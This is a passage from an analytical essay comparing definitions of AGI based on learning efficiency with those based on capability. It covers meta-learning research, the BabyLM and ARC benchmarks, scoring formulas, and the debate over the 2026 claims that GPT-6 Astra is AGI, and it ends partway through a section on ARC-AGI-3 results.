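Such a rule can also be represented in forms other than a neural network. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) compares several forms and suggests that many systems could benefit from using a language model to help search for the rule. It also recommends trying distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate the original rule, because this may improve performance and takes few extra resources.

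### Language agents and continual learning

When companies train language models with reinforcement learning, they usually reward each attempt at a task separately. This does little to encourage a model to use its first attempt to gather information for later ones. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) presents a training method called LaMer, which lets a model adapt over repeated attempts, much as RL² does. On the puzzle game Minesweeper, a model trained with LaMer succeeded more often than one trained in the standard way. It also kept more of the variety in its original behaviour, which standard training tended to reduce.

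In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) favor learner A over learner B. Their language agent plays several episodes against others, with its history and reflections included in its input, and only the reward in the final episode counts. It can therefore lose the first game on purpose to see how an opponent responds. In a real negotiation, where the first deal also costs money, it would be more sensible to score the total reward across episodes, as RL² does.

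*Meta-TTL* (2026) applies the same structure to the policy an agent follows to improve itself. Developers normally write this policy by hand. In the inner loop, a language agent attempts a task several times using a candidate policy. The outer loop repeatedly revises the policy based on how much the agent improved. The developers then freeze the policy and use it on new tasks.

That freeze separates these methods from continual learning, in which a system keeps acquiring new skills while retaining old ones. RL² and AdA both clear their memory when the task changes, so an agent of this kind that masters one maze starts the next with the same skills and the same ability to learn that it had before.

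The formula for $J$ doesn't reward that kind of improvement either, because it treats each task as a fresh start. One learner might need 6 hours for every task, while another needs 10 hours for its first, 8 for its second and 5 for its third because it reuses what it learned. After three tasks, the first learner has spent 18 hours and the second 23. A designer who wants the second learner has to score a long sequence of tasks in order.

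GoodAI, a company in Prague, wanted to build such a learner. In its research plan, *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence*, Rosa and Feyereisl (2016) argue that the most useful skills include the ability to acquire more skills. They give the example of a newborn who has to get to the airport. She has almost no chance of working this out from scratch, but she can do it if she first learns to crawl, then to walk and open doors. Her parents can help her learn these skills without knowing that she will later need to reach an airport. Rosa and Feyereisl think that developers can likewise teach general skills step by step without specifying an overall objective in advance.

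Their plan depends on avoiding the problem Voss and Jovanović raised about neural networks, which is that new learning can erase old skills. Yang and colleagues make a related complaint that examples in the input and external memory don't give current language agents a lasting ability to adapt. Their training puts this ability into the model's parameters, but what the agent learns about a particular opponent stays in its input.

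### Fixing the budget instead

Developers can avoid the outer loop by fixing the amount of data or time and competing for the best result. The model can then train on an ordinary objective, such as predicting text, while researchers pursue efficiency by trying different designs.

Language is an obvious place to do this because models read so much more than children hear. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a post on the website of Wellesley College's computer science department, works out a ceiling for a child. At 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, a four-year-old would have heard

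$$100 \times 60 \times 12 \times 365 \times 4 \approx 105 \text{ million words}$$

The post calls this ceiling "ludicrously high" and suggests that the real number is 10 to 100 times lower. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, or around 225 billion words, which is more than 2,000 times the ceiling. Developers have since trained models on trillions of tokens.

The post concludes that current language models are a dead end for AGI because a system that is bad at learning lacks an important part of intelligence. It also argues against the objection that evolution has pretrained the child, noting that the human genome holds only about 700 megabytes, while a small language model needs about 12 gigabytes of memory. That is a good argument against an inherited store of language but not, as the post accepts, against an inherited way of learning. Counting words also leaves out everything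 a child sees, touches and tries. The gap in data is real, but it doesn't show how much of the child's advantage comes from a better learning method.

In 2023, a group of researchers launched the BabyLM challenge, a contest based on this gap. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder track, and the organisers test its grammar and understanding. They chose the larger limit because children hear at most about 100 million words by the age of 13. At an even pace, that would be at most about 30 million by the age of four, so the Wellesley post's lower estimates may be too low.

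A limit on text doesn't limit computation, so a team can improve its score by training the model on the same text many times. Other contests limit time. In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants use the same hardware and compete to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible. A design that wins there could do badly at BabyLM, which limits text, because it may depend on processing a lot of text quickly.

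Which learner is ahead also depends on the size of the budget. In the table of learners above, B is ahead with a budget of one or two examples, and A is ahead with three. A method that wins at 10 million words may therefore lose at 10 trillion, which is one reason large companies can reasonably ignore it. Contest results also leave out failed designs, so they don't show how inefficient the search was if a team trained 500 models to find one that learns well from 10 million words.

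Some new laboratories have made efficient learning their main aim. Chollet co-founded one, Ndea, in 2025 to build systems that can learn as efficiently as people. Silver's "superlearner" company instead emphasizes learning without human text, though such a system could still use vast amounts of its own experience.

### Buying learning efficiency

Chollet's objection to treating skill as intelligence also applies to fast learning. Developers can make a system skilled at a task by training it on enough data about that task, and meta-learning lets them make it a fast learner on a set of tasks in the same way. AdA received rewards for meeting goals in XLand, and it became good at learning what XLand required.

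The limit shows in one of the hand-designed tests, where the agent had to use one object as a tool to move another, a situation that almost never arises in XLand. Human players managed it, but AdA didn't. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) describes the same limit in general terms for a system that meta-learns to predict its environment. The system's predictions carry over to a new environment only if the training distribution could have produced it. Even in a familiar environment, predictions can fail if the agent starts behaving in new ways, since the predictor may have no training on the situations that follow.

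*METTA* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It tested an agent with a long memory on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and kept whole families of tasks out of training. On those families, the agent's success rate beat other methods' by up to about 40%, so the gains extended beyond the families it had practised. But the new tasks were close to related old ones in the agent's internal representations, and learning to push one object partly prepares a robot arm to push another, so this was a smaller jump than the tool use that AdA lacked.

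DiscoRL's rules transferred the furthest of the systems described here, and it isn't clear how much further they will transfer. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) points out a difficulty with teamwork. When two agents learn together, a change in one alters the situations and rewards the other encounters, and the other's response then changes what the first encounters. A rule discovered by agents working alone was not developed under these conditions.

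Developers could try to widen the distribution by having a computer generate the environments. *GREMLIN* (2026) replaced the human-designed games in DiscoRL's method with random neural networks, although a person still selected which ones to use. The experiment trained one rule on 16 of these environments, with small agents because the budget was limited, and did not show whether longer training would produce a competitive rule.

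The amount of experience the outer loop uses is easier to defend. Rosa and Feyereisl say that once a system has a skill, it no longer matters how long the skill took to find, because using it takes so much less effort than searching for it again. The same could be true of skill at learning. If meta-training takes a million hours of experience and reduces the experience needed for each new task from 100 hours to 1, the hours saved match the hours of meta-training after about 10,100 tasks. That is more tasks than any person will ever learn, but developers can copy a trained system, and a thousand copies would need to learn only about ten tasks each. If the new tasks fall outside the meta-training distribution, the saving of 99 hours per task may disappear.

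## The case for defining AGI by what a system can do

A company that buys a copy of a trained system has little reason to care how much experience went into the original. If the system handles insurance claims as well as the staff do, it threatens their jobs whether it learned from a hundred claims or a hundred million. Likewise, a program that can break into a power grid's computers is dangerous even if all of its skill came from training data.

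Many people therefore want AGI to mean a system that can do certain things, however it came to do them. They also argue that this definition is more practical, because outsiders can test what a finished system does but can't measure how efficiently it learned without knowing its training data, which companies often keep secret.

These are good reasons to measure capabilities, but weaker reasons to care about a single threshold called AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including a system that can create a pandemic pathogen and one that can attack critical infrastructure. A government worried about pandemics should test for skill in virology, and should not be reassured if the system is bad at music.

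### Work, levels and human abilities

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't mention learning, so a system would qualify whether it learned each job in a week or had every skill built in from the start. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly also considered a purely financial criterion, $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject such criteria because a narrow technology like the iPhone can generate billions without being generally intelligent.

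ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's ARC benchmark, objects to economic definitions for a different reason. It accepts that automating most work is a useful goal, but considers it a bad measure of intelligence, since developers can make a system more skilled by giving it more training data, without making it more intelligent. Someone who uses OpenAI's definition could agree and reply that they want to know when AI will transform the economy, not what intelligence is.

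In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris published "Levels of AGI", which rates systems by generality, the range of tasks they can do, and performance, how well they do them compared with people. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) summarise the levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, "competent" AGI matches the median skilled adult on most tasks, "expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" AGI reaches the 99th, and "superhuman" AGI beats everyone. The Go program AlphaGo counts as virtuoso narrow AI. The general models of about 2024 were "emerging" AGI, one level below competent.

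*Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that Morris and colleagues focus on capabilities rather than the processes behind them. Their scheme includes learning as one of those capabilities. The table of levels, as adapted in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), describes a general system as able to do many non-physical tasks, "including metacognitive tasks like learning new skills". That wording doesn't limit how much training the system may have had beforehand. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scheme treats generality as all or nothing. A system that can do two tasks and one that can do two thousand might both count as narrow, so they propose five degrees of generality.

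Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this precise, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed by analysing which test results tend to go together. They chose ten broad abilities, worth 10 points each, and scored two OpenAI models:

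| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Two of these abilities involve learning. On-the-spot reasoning includes working out an unstated rule from feedback, and long-term memory storage is the ability to keep learning from recent experience. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, a deficit that Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia. Users can partly hide the problem by putting a lot of material into a model's input, but Hendrycks and colleagues think this is expensive and won't work for tasks that depend on weeks of accumulated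 context.

Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term AGI for a score of 100%. No system can therefore qualify without continual learning, even though memory storage is worth only 10% of the score. Some of their tests also measure efficiency to a modest degree. In one, a system has to recall the gist of a story after hearing it once, which requires learning from a single example.

Google DeepMind followed "Levels of AGI" with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which calls the earlier paper a first step and adds a taxonomy of the important aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match. It criticizes earlier efforts, including those of Chollet and of Hendrycks and colleagues, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. In such a taxonomy, learning is one ability among several, whereas for Chollet it defines intelligence.

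### Learning and competence

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) gives the clearest reason for separating learning from competence. People call a child intelligent because the child learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because of what the expert can do. Drexler imagines an expert who can no longer form long-term memories because of a drug or a neurological defect. We would still recognise the expert's intelligence if they kept coming up with brilliant solutions. AI developers routinely separate learning from competence by releasing a fixed version of a trained system, which does its work without learning from it.

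Drexler only partly supports defining intelligence by competence. He criticises the standard definitions of superintelligence for describing only what a system can do, and he thinks general intelligence requires an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. But he thinks this ability can be in the process that develops products instead of in the products themselves. A company might build a translator this year, a driving system next year and a design program after that. None of the three could learn the others' tasks, but the company's development process could keep producing new skills.

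Voss would say that the intelligence in this example is external, since it belongs to the engineers. Drexler expects AI to take over more and more of the engineers' work, including the design of new AI. If that happens, the external intelligence will become artificial too, and a collection of specialised systems could be general as a whole without containing a general learner.

### How copying can make up for slow learning

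Suppose a person can learn a clerical job from 500 examples, while an AI system needs 10,000 times as many, or 5 million. By Chollet's standard the system looks like a terrible learner. But suppose its developers then copy it to a million workplaces. Training a new person at each of them would take 500 million examples in total. The system needed 5 million, which comes to 5 per workplace, or one hundredth of what a person needs. In general,

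$$\frac{\text{system's examples per workplace}}{\text{person's examples}} = \frac{R}{N}$$

where $R$ is how many times more examples the system needs and $N$ is the number of workplaces. The two are equal at 10,000 workplaces, and beyond that the slow learner uses less data overall.

Drexler makes the same point about costs. When developers spread them over $N$ agents, the cost per agent falls in proportion to $1/N$. Copies can also collect the data. When Drexler was writing, Tesla was producing about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware, and a fleet that pools its experience gains it far faster than any single driver could. People can't pool their experience this way, so every generation of children has to learn arithmetic again.

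Drexler's argument applies to agents that "share similar tasks", and the advantage can disappear quickly when the tasks differ. Suppose 1% of the clerical job is different at every workplace, because each has its own forms and unwritten rules. Of the 500 examples a person needs to learn the job, 5 are for this part. If the system is as inefficient here as elsewhere, it needs 50,000 examples for this part at every workplace, and copying doesn't help because those examples are useless anywhere else. The remaining 99% of the job still takes only about 5 examples per workplace. In total, the system needs about 50,005 examples per workplace, a hundred times as many as a person, whereas it would need only a hundredth as many as a person if the job were the same everywhere.

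That calculation is too pessimistic if knowing most of a job makes the rest easier to learn, as it usually does for people. The system would break even if it needed only about a hundred times as many local examples as a person, rather than 10,000 times. But to need that few, it would have to learn more efficiently, at least on jobs like this one.

Copying also fails if nobody can pool the data. Hospitals and law firms may be unable to share their records, or even a model trained on them. If each organisation has 100 of the million workplaces and has to train its own system, then $N$ is 100, and the system uses 100 times as many examples per workplace as a person does. For a new disease or a newly invented machine, 5 million examples may not exist anywhere.

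So slow learning matters more for work that is local, private or new than for work that is the same everywhere. People who define AGI by economic performance and people who define it by learning may disagree less than they appear to. If most valuable work has a local part that keeps changing, a system must learn efficiently to outperform people at most of it. Researchers could then define AGI by performance and still make learning efficiency their target.

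### Does general ability fit on one scale?

Performance and generality need precise definitions if anyone is to measure them separately. In 2021, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a pair that starts from a graph of how often a system succeeds at each level of difficulty. Capability, $\Psi$, is the area under the curve. Generality is 1 divided by the spread,

$$S = \sqrt{\Psi \, (2H - \Psi)}$$

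where $H$ is the average difficulty of the tasks the system solves. Spread is zero, and generality infinite, for a system that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it. Three imaginary systems show how this works:

| System | Tasks it solves | Capability | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All tasks up to difficulty 5, none above | 5 | 0 |
| B | Half the tasks at every difficulty from 0 to 10 | 5 | 5 |
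| C | All tasks up to difficulty 2, none above | 2 | 0 |

B could be a specialist that solves the hardest problems in half of all fields and fails at the simplest ones in the other half. It is as capable as A but much less general. C is like an assistant that handles all simple requests but no harder ones, so it is more general than B and less capable. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measures to people, other animals and AI systems, they found that capability and generality did not always go together. Some very specialised individuals were highly capable, and some general ones were not.

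The results depend on how the evaluator ranks difficulty. If the evaluator ranks tasks by how hard people find them, a robot that can do calculus but can't fold a shirt will look like a specialist. A ranking based on the computation each task requires might place folding a shirt above calculus, and the same robot would look more general. The experiments also measured only skills the subjects already had, although researchers could use the same measures for learning.

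Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that researchers should evaluate generality instead of trying to measure intelligence. They point out that models that do better on ARC don't necessarily do better on LMArena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer, or on practical tasks such as extracting names from a text. This is a good reason not to choose a chatbot by its ARC score, but a weaker argument against ARC itself, because Chollet never claimed that learning efficiency predicts how well people will like a model's answers.

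They also describe three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains for average performance across all three sports and succeeds. Another assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and builds a robot that can't play polo. The third tries to build in a general "athletic intelligence" but fails, because no single set of qualities meets the conflicting demands of the three sports. The example shows that an engineer can aim for breadth without believing in a hidden quantity called intelligence. But the successful engineer knew about polo in advance, and Chollet asks what would happen if the robots then had to play tennis.

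Their mathematics also has a problem. They credit their measure of generality to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, but the formula they print measures how widely the difficulties of the solved tasks are spread around their average. System A has a spread of about 3.2 and system C about 0.8, so the formula makes A less general than C, even though A solves everything C solves and more. This is probably unintended, and their main argument doesn't depend on the formula.

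The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel have a broader objection to ranking minds on one scale. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), they expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with failures that few people would make, sometimes within the same field, which they call "strange intelligence". Anyone who gives such a system a single score has to divide all of cognition into types of task and decide how much each one matters. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that another equally plausible set of weights will always give a very different result.

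Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, give GPT-5 a total of 57% by weighting ten abilities equally. It would get 100% if only mathematics and reading and writing counted, and zero if only memory storage counted. They admit that other weights could be reasonable, and recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so its total is at least as high whatever the weights. But the ranking can depend on the weights when each system is better at something, as with GPT-5 and a person who can remember last week but can't do calculus.

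Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that tests designed for people mean the same thing for machines. In people, solving IQ test puzzles may go along with wider abilities, but we can't assume it does in a language model. This is a serious problem for definitions that borrow human tests, although testing ten abilities separately is safer than relying on one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same reasoning to failures, arguing that a silly mistake doesn't prove a system lacks general intelligence. People have blind spots too, such as being unable to sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

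Their objection applies equally to learning efficiency, since any overall score for it also depends on the weights an evaluator gives to different tasks.

### The values in a definition

Critics argue that those weights express values. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists, among rival definitions, one that treats intelligence as "value-dependent cognitive performance", which the people measuring it help to construct. What people value also changes. In IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, the psychologist Anna Ivanova said that before encyclopedias and the internet, people considered knowing many facts a hallmark of intelligence. People now increasingly admire the ability to solve new problems.

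OpenAI's definition gives no weight to caring for one's own children, because nobody pays for it. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the speed of simple tasks as much weight as reasoning. Chollet's formula has an explicit term for how much the evaluator values each task, so a definition based on learning also depends on someone's judgment of how much each task matters.

Such definitions can still be useful. A government that sets a poverty line also makes a value judgement, but once the line is set, the number of people below it is a matter of fact. Because choosing a definition is a value judgement, though, more data on AI systems won't settle which one to use. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, adds that whoever sets the definition decides when people can say that AGI has arrived, which can affect company valuations and trigger regulation. He wants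 anyone assessing a definition to ask who wrote it, who profits from it and who has the power to revise it.

### The claims of September 2026

These questions became more pressing when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the release as the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither specified a definition, test or threshold.

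Both men have a commercial interest in the claim. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors. Huang was also announcing AGI for the second time that year, as TechSpot pointed out in *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The first time, he cited the popularity of AI agents. None of this makes the claim false, but it is a reason to ask what would count as evidence for it.

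Aguilera Briones had already tested a similar claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He sorted definitions into families according to what they treat as an achievement, and checked the claim against each one:

| Family | What counts as an achievement | Does the claim succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Doing tasks well | Yes |
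| Economic | Replacing human labour | Undecided without evidence on jobs |
| Capability levels | Reaching a given place in a scheme of capabilities | No |
| Psychometric | Matching people across a range of mental tests | No |
| Skill acquisition | Learning new tasks efficiently | No |
| Deflationary | Nothing, because the term is not fit for a yes-or-no verdict | No verdict |

He did all the scoring himself and used evidence from 2024 and 2025, so his answers are not direct evidence about Astra. The more lasting result is that people who define AGI by what a system can do disagree with each other. The claim held under definitions that only required a system to be better than an adult at many tasks, and failed under those that required a minimum standard across most tasks or a full set of human abilities.

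The evidence on Astra is stronger but still uneven. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level maths problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a text-only computer interface. Without the results of skilled adults on the same tasks, we can't use these percentages to place Astra on DeepMind's levels. Researchers haven't directly tested Astra on some of the other proposed components of general intelligence.

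In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester announced that Astra met the definition of AGI it had published 13 months earlier, and that it would not make the definition stricter in response. Applying a published definition gave Forrester a clear and consistent verdict, but whether the verdict is right depends on whether the definition is a good one.

Astra also gave people who define AGI by learning some reason to be impressed, because it did very well on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's test of how agents cope with unfamiliar environments. But ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. In Information Age's article *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh said that the benchmark measures only one part of human intelligence, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because it is general.

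The AGI Society lists many other candidates. In one, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that a system able to do at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. They set this standard before Astra appeared, so nobody can accuse them of choosing tasks because Astra fails them.

Within days of the announcements, OpenAI also proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid motion. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped formalise and check it. The AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with what several systems did together. Drexler would have less reason to separate the systems, because he attributes general intelligence to the whole process that develops new capabilities. But that process still includes OpenAI's researchers, so calling it general would partly describe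 them.

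## What happened when learning efficiency became a benchmark

In 2019, Chollet published his definition of intelligence along with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). He later co-founded ARC Prize, which runs contests on the test. ARC Prize now calls the original version ARC-AGI-1 and has released two successors. Researchers have had a public target meant to reward efficient learning for seven years.

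### What an ARC puzzle looks like

An ARC puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), a puzzle typically has three example pairs, the grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and the test-taker gets two attempts.

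Here is a miniature version of a puzzle that Hackett describes in *The biggest mistake in AI research*, where P is pink, Y is yellow and dots are empty cells:

$$\text{Example 1:}\quad \begin{matrix} P & \cdot & \cdot \\ P & P & \cdot \\ \cdot & \cdot & \cdot \end{matrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{matrix} P & Y & \cdot \\ P & P & \cdot \\ \cdot & \cdot & \cdot \end{matrix}$$

$$\text{Example 2:}\quad \begin{matrix} \cdot & \cdot & \cdot \\ \cdot & P & P \\ \cdot & \cdot & P \end{matrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{matrix} \cdot & \cdot & \cdot \\ \cdot & P & P \\ \cdot & Y & P \end{matrix}$$

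$$\text{Test:}\quad \begin{matrix} \cdot & P & P \\ \cdot & P & \cdot \\ \cdot & \cdot & \cdot \end{matrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \;?$$

In both examples, yellow completes a two-by-two square, so the answer is to put yellow in the right-hand cell of the middle row. The first example alone might suggest that yellow goes at the top right of the pink shape, but in the second example it is at the bottom left.

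Solving this puzzle takes no reading or factual knowledge, but the solver has to see three touching cells as one object and recognise an incomplete square. Both abilities belong to Core Knowledge, which Chollet and colleagues say children typically acquire before age four. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains that the puzzles assume nothing else because a puzzle in written English would put people who don't know English at a disadvantage and favour a machine trained on huge amounts of English text.

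### Why the score left out efficiency

In 2024 and 2025, the contests ranked entries only by the share of hidden puzzles they solved. Under the right conditions, this kind of skill score can stand in for efficiency, even though the benchmark's inventor denies that skill shows intelligence.

Chollet's formula divides achievement by priors and experience. If all entrants start with only Core Knowledge and see the same three examples of each puzzle, the denominator is about the same for everyone. An entrant that solves 60 of 120 puzzles has then used the same information more efficiently than one that solves 30, so ranking entrants by skill also ranks them by efficiency.

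The ranking fails if one entrant has practised on a million similar puzzles. Keeping the test puzzles out of the training data isn't enough to prevent this, because developers can prepare a system for cases it has never seen. For example, a chess programmer can write a rule for an unusual opening that never comes up in training. Chollet therefore wanted the test to require developer-aware generalisation, which means handling situations that are new to both the system and its developers. He gave every puzzle a different rule and kept the final test puzzles secret.

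Hackett points out two ways around this. Developers can guess what the hidden puzzles will be like and generate their own. And a developer who starts from a language model benefits from whatever it learned about IQ tests and visual patterns, even if the developer knows little about them.

### What won the contests

The first contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winning program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, according to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Much of the relevant knowledge therefore came from the people who wrote the operations, as it had with the 1960s program ANALOGY.

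In 2024, a team called the ARChitects reached 53.5%. According to Hackett, they first trained a language model on a large number of artificial puzzles. Then, for each test puzzle, their program generated many variants of the puzzle's examples and trained the model further on them before answering. Rotating all the grids in a puzzle, for instance, gives a new example of much the same rule. This is test-time training, in which a system adjusts its parameters for the problem it is solving.

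Hackett thinks the resemblance to human learning is misleading, since people don't need hundreds of variants of a puzzle and the program discarded what it had learned after each puzzle. The second problem is partly due to the test, because each ARC puzzle follows a different rule and there is little benefit in keeping what was learned from the last one.

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with puzzles that combine several rules. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one, compared with 30 for the original puzzles. Chollet and colleagues report that the winning team that year, NVARC, solved 24% of the hidden puzzles for 20 cents each. NVARC relied heavily on artificial training data and built on the method of the ARChitects, who came second with 16.5%.

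Hackett concludes that the 2025 winner was probably less intelligent than the 2024 winner by Chollet's definition, because it needed more data. The 2025 puzzles were also harder, so the comparison is uncertain. The leaderboard couldn't have shown which winner was more intelligent by this definition, because it didn't record how much training each entry had.

CompressARC, another 2025 entry, starts each puzzle with random parameters and trains only on that puzzle, for about 20 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. It has 76,000 parameters, while NVARC's model had 4 billion. It solved 20% of one set of the original puzzles and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2. NVARC scored six times higher on ARC-AGI-2 and placed higher on the leaderboard, with the help of practice on other puzzles. CompressARC had no such practice, so it might well rank higher on learning efficiency. The contest's judges gave it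 third prize for best paper.

Chollet had warned that researchers improve what they measure by the easiest means available. He designed ARC so that the easiest means would be efficient learning, but the leading contestants found it easier to make more puzzles.

### Reasoning models

The largest commercial models can't compete for the main prize, because entries have to run offline on limited hardware, but ARC Prize tests them separately. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the original version of the benchmark. It was one of the first reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Hackett puts the price at $456,000 for 100 puzzles, but that is the retail price, and OpenAI may have paid a different amount.

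To Hackett, that was the price of reaching first place by brute force. ARC Prize called the result a breakthrough, and the *ARC-AGI-3* report gives the better argument for that view. Five years of larger models and more training text had done little for scores on ARC-AGI-1, and even in March 2026 the latest language models did poorly on it without a reasoning stage. Scores improved when models used more computation while working on a puzzle. This was extremely expensive, but using more computation to solve a new problem is different from practising for it beforehand.

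Scores on ARC-AGI-2 then rose quickly. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% of the puzzles at 81 cents each. The company Poetiq raised this to 54%, at $31 each, by using software that made the model repeatedly check and improve its answers. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on both versions of the benchmark at a negligible cost per puzzle, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

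A model that answers cheaply may have practised heavily in training, so low cost doesn't show that it learned from little data. ARC Prize believes such practice happened, whether or not anyone intended it. A company can have a model invent and solve ARC-like puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, a new one is likely to resemble something the model has practised.

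The foundation offers one piece of evidence, from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC's data files represent colours as numbers, and the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. This is good evidence that ARC data was in the model's training material. It doesn't show deliberate training on the puzzles, because hundreds of them are public and the model could have picked up the code from web pages about them.

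### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo an action and click on any cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The screen changes only when the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

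Anyone can play 25 of the 135 games. ARC Prize keeps the other 110 hidden, half for testing commercial models and half for the contest. The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make every game different from existing video games and from each other. In one check, they compared the length of a single program that solved two games with the combined length of two programs that solved one each. If the single program was less than half as long, the games probably had too much in common. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and use different mechanics so that practising on the public set helps less.

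The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people took. For each level $l$, it is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\; \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

where $a_l$ is the system's number of actions and $h_l$ is roughly the median for the people who completed the level. A level the system doesn't complete scores zero. (The report's printed formula squares the cap as well, which would allow 132%, but its text gives 115% as the maximum.) The score for a game with $n$ levels, of which the system completes the first $k$, is

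$$E = \min\left(\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + k}{1 + 2 + \dots + n},\; \frac{1 S_1 + 2 S_2 + \dots + n S_n}{1 + 2 + \dots + n}\right)$$

Later levels therefore count for more, and high efficiency on the early ones can't make up for failing to finish. The overall score is the average over all games.

Suppose a game has five levels. A system matches people on the first three, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth. The fourth level scores $(1/2)^2 = 0.25$, and the game scores

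$$\frac{1 + 2 + 3 + 4 \times 0.25 + 0}{15} \approx 47\%$$

ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves in the game as actions. Reasoning between moves is unlimited and doesn't count, and neither does training. In terms of Chollet's formula, the benchmark measures something like the experience a system needs after it first encounters a task, but not its prior knowledge. It is still the first version of ARC to score efficiency of any kind.

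ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, not that a typical person can complete them all. The testers were members of the public who had never seen the games, and their median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

### From 0.5% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, no leading model scored above 1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview initially led with 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The original rules compared systems with the second-best of ten human players. By April, ARC Prize had switched to the human median, a more lenient baseline, and revised the scores, which put Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%.

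These scores are low mainly because the models left levels unfinished, although squaring also lowers the scores of inefficient systems. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline, so every level a model completes is worth at least $(1/5)^2 = 4\%$ of its full value. Opus 4.6's total of 0.50% therefore means that it completed at most an eighth of the levels, weighted by importance.

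The scores later in the year, all from ARC Prize's standard setup, were much higher:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
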